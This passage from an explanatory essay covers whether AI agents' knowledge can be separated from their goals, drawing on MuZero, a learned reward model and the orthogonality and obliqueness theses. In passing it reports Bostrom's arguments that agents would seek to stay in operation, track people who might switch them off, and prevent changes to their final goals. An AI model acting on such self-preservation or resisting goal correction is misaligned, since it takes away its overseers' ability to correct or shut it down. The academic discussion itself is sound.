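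Lee and colleagues prove that a selector that first predicts the run cannot beat the best possible selector that chooses directly from the same information. The prediction is calculated from the task and the programs, so it contains no new evidence. Prediction may still help a real network, which may need intermediate steps to make full use of the information it has. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the comparison between real networks as a question for experiment.

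They also give an example where training on the whole log of a run leads to the wrong choice. Each log has one entry for success and ten irrelevant entries, all of them either 0 or 1:

| | Chance that the success entry is 1 | Chance that each other entry is 1 | Average over all 11 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Program 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Suppose the model can only use one probability for all the entries in a program's log. Maximum likelihood then sets each program's probability to its average in the last column, so the model picks program 2, which is much less likely to succeed than program 1. The same model trained only on the success entry would pick program 1. This is the old argument for decision-aware model learning, with irrelevant log entries in place of irrelevant parts of an image.

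Lee and colleagues trained their own World Reward Model, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs, each labelled with the program that did better when both were run. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent before this training and 53 to 62 per cent for general-purpose language models. It replaced most of the runs in two research agents, cutting the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 for AIDE and 7.5 for ML-Master. Their average scores stayed within 0.01 of the original agents' scores, although each agent attempted each task only once.

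The test covered the same 26 tasks as the training data, and many of the same programs appeared in both. On the 501 pairs where neither program had appeared in the training data, accuracy fell to 71.5 per cent. On a small set of programs for ten tasks from another collection, ForeCritic was right 70.3 per cent of the time and a general-purpose model 63.7 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. ForeCritic may therefore have partly learned which kinds of program do better on particular tasks.

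ForeCritic was also trained for only one goal, a high test score. To choose the program that uses the least memory, it would need new labels, whereas an accurate model of the full logs could use any memory figures they contained. But only part of ForeCritic is task-shaped. Lee and colleagues started with a pretrained language model with 9 billion parameters, froze it, and trained only a small set of added weights and the part that outputs the choice. Removing these additions would recover the original model. A different goal would require new additions and more runs to train them, but not another round of pretraining.

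## Whether task-shaped models count against separating knowledge from goals

Reward shaped MuZero's whole network, so it has no part like ForeCritic's frozen language model. If most capable agents turn out to be like MuZero, an agent's knowledge may not be independent of its goals. People who think it is independent often cite the orthogonality thesis, so it matters exactly what the thesis claims.

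### What Bostrom and Armstrong claim

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". For example, an agent could excel at all of these and want only to calculate the digits of pi.

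*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's work, says that skill must presumably include an ability to acquire reasonably true beliefs. Skill still differs from a stock of facts, because two agents could have that ability to the same degree and have acquired very different beliefs.

Bostrom discusses beliefs mainly to answer the objection that a very intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that believing them would change what it wants. The philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire would defeat this objection, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He allows, for example, that an intelligent system might contain nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires. His orthogonality thesis therefore does not require knowledge and goals to be separable inside the agent.

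He also accepts that an agent's goals affect which facts are worth knowing. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do with it than without it. Suppose the delivery robot's corridor lights are red half the time, and its new job gives a reward of 10 for entering the office when they are red and −10 when they are blue. Without knowing the colour, the robot can expect 0 at best. If it knows the colour, it can enter only when the lights are red and expect 5, so the information is worth 5. For ordinary deliveries, it is worth nothing. Bostrom notes that an agent may prefer to know less if knowledge takes a lot of resources to acquire or store.

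Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends a narrower version of the thesis. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, except goals that are too complex to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient. His claim covers only which agents could exist, not how an agent's goals might change as it becomes more intelligent.

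One of his arguments imagines a being with unlimited resources that designs an agent to achieve some goal in our world. Anyone who denies the thesis for that goal has to claim that the being must fail. The argument allows the designer to tailor the agent's world model to the goal. If the best agent for counting grains of sand knew different things from the best agent for making paperclips, both agents would still be possible.

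### An argument from task-shaped models

A stronger claim is that an agent's knowledge forms a separate store, to which an engineer could attach any goal. Task-shaped models suggest an argument against this:

1. An agent with limited capacity that trains on one reward drops the facts that this reward does not require.
2. Different rewards require different facts.
3. Two agents that are equally good at pursuing different goals will therefore know different things.
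4. An engineer therefore cannot replace one agent's goal with the other's without losing some of its skill.

Bostrom's remarks on the value of knowledge support the claim that different rewards require different facts. But the claim that agents drop the facts they do not need is too strong. Value equivalence allows a model to leave facts out but does not require it to, and the probing studies found that trained networks retain some details by copying their input. A more accurate premise is that an agent with a value-equivalent model has no reliable reason to keep facts it does not need.

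The conclusion also depends on which goals the engineer swaps. If all the delivery robot's rewards are doubled, its model remains as useful as before. A chess program that had to lose on purpose could still use its model of how the pieces move, although its evaluations of which moves are good would lead it to the wrong ones. A robot that had never encoded the colour of the lights could not do a job that depended on it. The loss from changing a goal can be anything from zero to total, depending on how much the new goal requires that the old one allowed the agent to omit.

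### Possible agents and trained agents

The most direct reply is that the thesis concerns which agents are possible, whereas the argument concerns what one method of training produces. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive*, an online post about the thesis, explains the difference by the order of the quantifiers. Written out, the two claims are:

- **Orthogonality:** for every goal, there is a possible skilled agent that pursues it.
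- **Interchangeability:** there is a body of knowledge that makes a skilled agent when combined with any goal.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could be true even if every goal needed its own specially built agent. MuZero is therefore not a counterexample, although DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. It also fails as a counterexample because Armstrong defines an artificial intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations, which a network that plays only Breakout cannot do.

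If the thesis is only about possible agents, however, it does not show that developers could build an intelligent system first and choose its goal later. Another commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* calls this kind of freedom "design-time orthogonality" and regards it as the core of the thesis. Bostrom does not claim that developers would have this freedom, and he warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the rest of the agent.

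Armstrong comes closer to interchangeability when he discusses oracles, by which he means superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world. A less capable agent with some goal could ask an oracle what each available action would lead to, then take the action that best served its goal. Together, they would pursue that goal with the oracle's intelligence. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to deny that oracles are possible. They would also have to believe that an agent with good predictive skill automatically loses it when its goal changes, which he finds very implausible.

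Losses like this are common among task-shaped models. The robot that underestimated its chance of reaching the dock predicted the results of deliveries correctly but those of recharging badly. But this shows only that the robot was not an oracle. An accurate simulator of the corridor would predict the results of either job, and any planner could use it. Interchangeability therefore holds wherever we can build a complete model and search it well enough. In larger environments, it depends on what the model leaves out.

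### Whether broad goals require the same knowledge

All this may be true of game-playing programs but not of more general agents. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would often have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving their technology. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible needs to know about computers, electricity and the people who might switch it off, and an agent that wants paperclips needs to know most of the same things. If they swapped goals, each might need to learn only a little, such as what counts as a paperclip.

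The theorem on general agents supports this reply, because it shows that competence at enough varied goals requires an accurate model of the environment. Agents also need to know things that matter to others. A delivery robot has a reason to track the colour of the lights if it has to bargain with a robot that cares about them.

The reply works less well for agents with few ways to act. A chess program that can only move pieces has no use for knowledge of electricity markets, however ambitious its goal is. Bostrom himself says that an agent with access to reliable expert advice might have little use for knowledge of its own. He expects an agent to value intelligence very highly in a special case, when its goals are nearly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence. Even then, the shared knowledge would not include every fact that a third goal might require. An agent that switched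 to protecting one species of beetle would need facts it had little reason to learn while calculating pi or making paperclips.

If the reply succeeds, it shows that knowledge can be separated from goals a good deal in practice, at least when the goals are broad. It does not show that the two are separate inside an agent, since two agents could know the same facts but store them in forms suited to their own goals.

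### Learning after the goal changes

An agent that lacks some knowledge can acquire it. Armstrong points out that someone with a gun to their head can take on almost any task without becoming more or less intelligent. They may have to learn how to do it, but they already know enough about the world to begin.

MuZero partly fits this picture. Schrittwieser and colleagues used nearly the same training procedure for all their games, so the procedure is largely independent of the goal, although each network it produces depends on it. If we count the learning procedure as the agent, an engineer can give it a new goal by changing the reward and letting it learn. The Meta-World experiments suggest that this can work well, at least for MuZero agents pretrained on ten tasks.

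Accepting this reply means giving up practical separability, which requires that the agent not have to relearn the world. That matters less if the agent has years to learn than if it has to act at once. Some facts are also impossible to recover later. If nobody recorded what colour the lights were yesterday, the robot cannot find out today whether they were red.

The ability to learn can also depend on the goal. MuZero failed completely at Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hard to find, although the same procedure had made it excellent at other games. Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity adds another difficulty. He argues that an agent usually has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. An agent that expects to prevent such changes has little reason to store facts that only a different goal would require.

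### Training the model without the reward

Designers can also avoid the problem by keeping the reward out of the model's training. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent made of separate modules. Its world model learns by predicting representations of what happens next. A cost module evaluates the predicted states, and the agent searches for actions that lead to a low cost. The cost module has a fixed part, which defines what the agent should avoid, and a trainable critic, which estimates future costs.

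This design has internal separability from the start, at least between the world model and the fixed cost. But the critic is a kind of value function, so if an engineer rewrote the fixed cost, the critic would still give estimates based on the old one until it was trained further. LeCun also includes a configurator module, which adjusts the other modules to the current task and can direct perception towards relevant information, so the task can still influence what the agent represents.

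The zero-shot agents show that reward-free training can work, so knowledge need not always be task-shaped. But they do not supply knowledge for every goal, because the training data and the loss still favour some facts over others. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* similarly argues that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) have "a more limited type of orthogonality".

### Whether MuZero contains a utility function

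A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. Armstrong observes that if designers write one into a program as a separate component, they can simply replace it with another. He considers neural networks the harder case because most have no such component. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal for getting an AI system to pursue human values, draws the same contrast. It assumes, most importantly, that the agent explicitly searches for actions that maximize a utility function, rather than being a single component trained end to end.

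MuZero falls between these designs because it searches explicitly but trains its components together. People in online discussions of AI alignment have disagreed about whether an engineer could give it a new utility function despite this joint training. One suggestion is to train a MuZero-like agent until its model matches the video game Minecraft, find where the model represents diamond tools, and write a function that counts them. The engineer would then train the whole agent again with this function in place of the score. One critic replied that a training signal is not the same as a goal inside the trained agent, and that the model's concept of a diamond tool might become unreliable as the agent grew more capable.

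Both sides granted that the model would match the game perfectly, but MuZero's losses do not require a perfect match, however long it trains. If diamond tools did not affect the score, a value-equivalent model could leave them out, and the engineer might find nothing about them in the model. The suggestion is more promising with a model trained to predict observations, or with one like Tamassia and colleagues' that names the relevant properties.

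Even if the engineer did find the concept, the hand-written function would not be the only thing directing the agent. MuZero's search relies on its policy prior and value function, and search without the prior mostly failed in He and colleagues' experiments. An agent that kept the old prior would still first consider the actions that suited the old goal. Retraining the whole agent would gradually correct this, but by then it would have relearned much of what the swap was supposed to preserve.

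### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), argues that intelligence and goals are neither independent nor certain to converge. Her main target is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality, which holds that building an intelligent agent for a goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. Taylor takes this to imply that the shortest program for such an agent should be about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a description of its goal.

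Taylor doubts this because a goal can use concepts the agent already has. Suppose the intelligence takes 1,000 lines of code, and describing a goal from scratch takes 100. If the agent's existing concepts cover 60 of those 100 lines, the whole program needs 1,040 lines instead of 1,100. Some combinations of intelligence and goal would then be simpler than others, and perhaps more likely to arise. A task-shaped model is an extreme case. MuZero's latent state in Go might make a goal about territory easy to specify and a goal about the colour of the board very hard to specify.

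She also argues that as an agent becomes more intelligent, the concepts in which its goals are expressed change. Suppose a robot is ordered to guard "the back room" of a house, then learns that the house has more rooms than it thought and that they connect differently. The old order may have no exact translation, and better knowledge of the house does not by itself determine which room to guard. Taylor thinks a similar problem arises when people try to apply their values to the world as physics describes it.

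In this argument, greater knowledge changes the goal, while in MuZero the goal limits what the agent knows. Together, the two cases suggest that goals and concepts can influence each other, which counts against internal separability. Taylor also doubts that the human brain divides neatly into beliefs and values, since reflection and language change both.

A commenter replied that the weak thesis still holds, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be possible for any goal that is coherent and uses concepts that closely match reality. This seems right. Taylor's arguments, which she does not present as rigorous proofs, are stronger against the claim that all goals are equally easy to combine with intelligence. She guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 would mean independence, but adds that it is unclear what such a number would measure. A commenter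 guessed 60. The experiments on MuZero can't settle how independent intelligence and values are, because they show how a reward shapes a model, not how an agent's goals change as it becomes more intelligent.

### Reading beliefs and goals from behaviour

Even if an agent has separate beliefs and goals, its behaviour may not reveal them. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, it chooses as though it were maximizing expected utility. The theorem derives the agent's probabilities and utilities jointly from those preferences. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once a zero point and a unit are chosen. The beliefs and the goal are therefore formally separable, in that one can write them down as two objects, but the agent does not necessarily store them separately.

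The uniqueness also depends on an assumption, which an example of Taylor's helps to show. Suppose that a path is blocked with a probability of 0.2. Driving forward has a utility of 10 if the path is clear and −5 if it is blocked, while turning back has a utility of 6 either way. A second robot believes that the path is blocked with a probability of 1/3, but cares half as much about everything that happens when it is. Their expected utilities are:

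| | Drive forward | Turn back |
|---|---|---|
| First robot | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | 6 |
| Second robot | 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 2.5 = 5.83 | 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 3 = 5 |

Each of the second robot's values is the first robot's divided by 1.2, so both will always choose the same actions. Savage excludes the second description by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world, so turning back cannot be worth 6 when the path is clear and 3 when it is blocked. But if an agent's preferences do depend on the state, the calculated probabilities may not be its beliefs.

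The same kind of compensation can occur inside an agent that uses a value-equivalent model. In the example where the model has the guard never moving, an engineer could not infer the rewards from the values without knowing what movements the model included.

Savage's agents are also perfectly consistent, which real ones are not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to divide this policy, π, into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases:

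p(R) = π

They prove that some planner fits any combination of reward and policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π will do. Three very different explanations are therefore available for anyone's behaviour:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person receives a reward for doing exactly what π prescribes, and the planner maximizes it.
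- The person receives a penalty for doing exactly what π prescribes, and the planner seeks the worst result.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Given a program for π, each of these explanations takes only a few more instructions, whereas a realistic account of a person's desires and biases takes many. Reversing the signs of both a realistic reward and its planner also gives an explanation of similar length, but one in which the person wants the opposite. Parts of this argument are informal and depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, but the difficulty is hard to avoid. Observers need some assumption about the person's rationality or desires that they cannot get from behaviour alone.

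Richens and colleagues describe how an agent's world model, goal and policy are related. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and a world model. Their procedure recovers the world model from the policy and known goals. They also assume that the agent is reasonably competent, which rules out planners that ignore the goal or seek the worst outcome. Cifuentes makes the same assumption in extending the result.

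A task-shaped agent may lose that competence when its goal changes, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret. The robot with the faulty model keeps driving to the office after an engineer gives it the rewards for recharging. An observer could conclude that its goal is still to make deliveries, or that its goal is now to recharge but its model predicts it would probably get stuck on the way to the dock. The engineer could find out which is right by checking the robot's transition table, which lists the chance of reaching the dock as 0.1. With a neural network, the engineer would have to find that number with a probe, if the network represents it at all.
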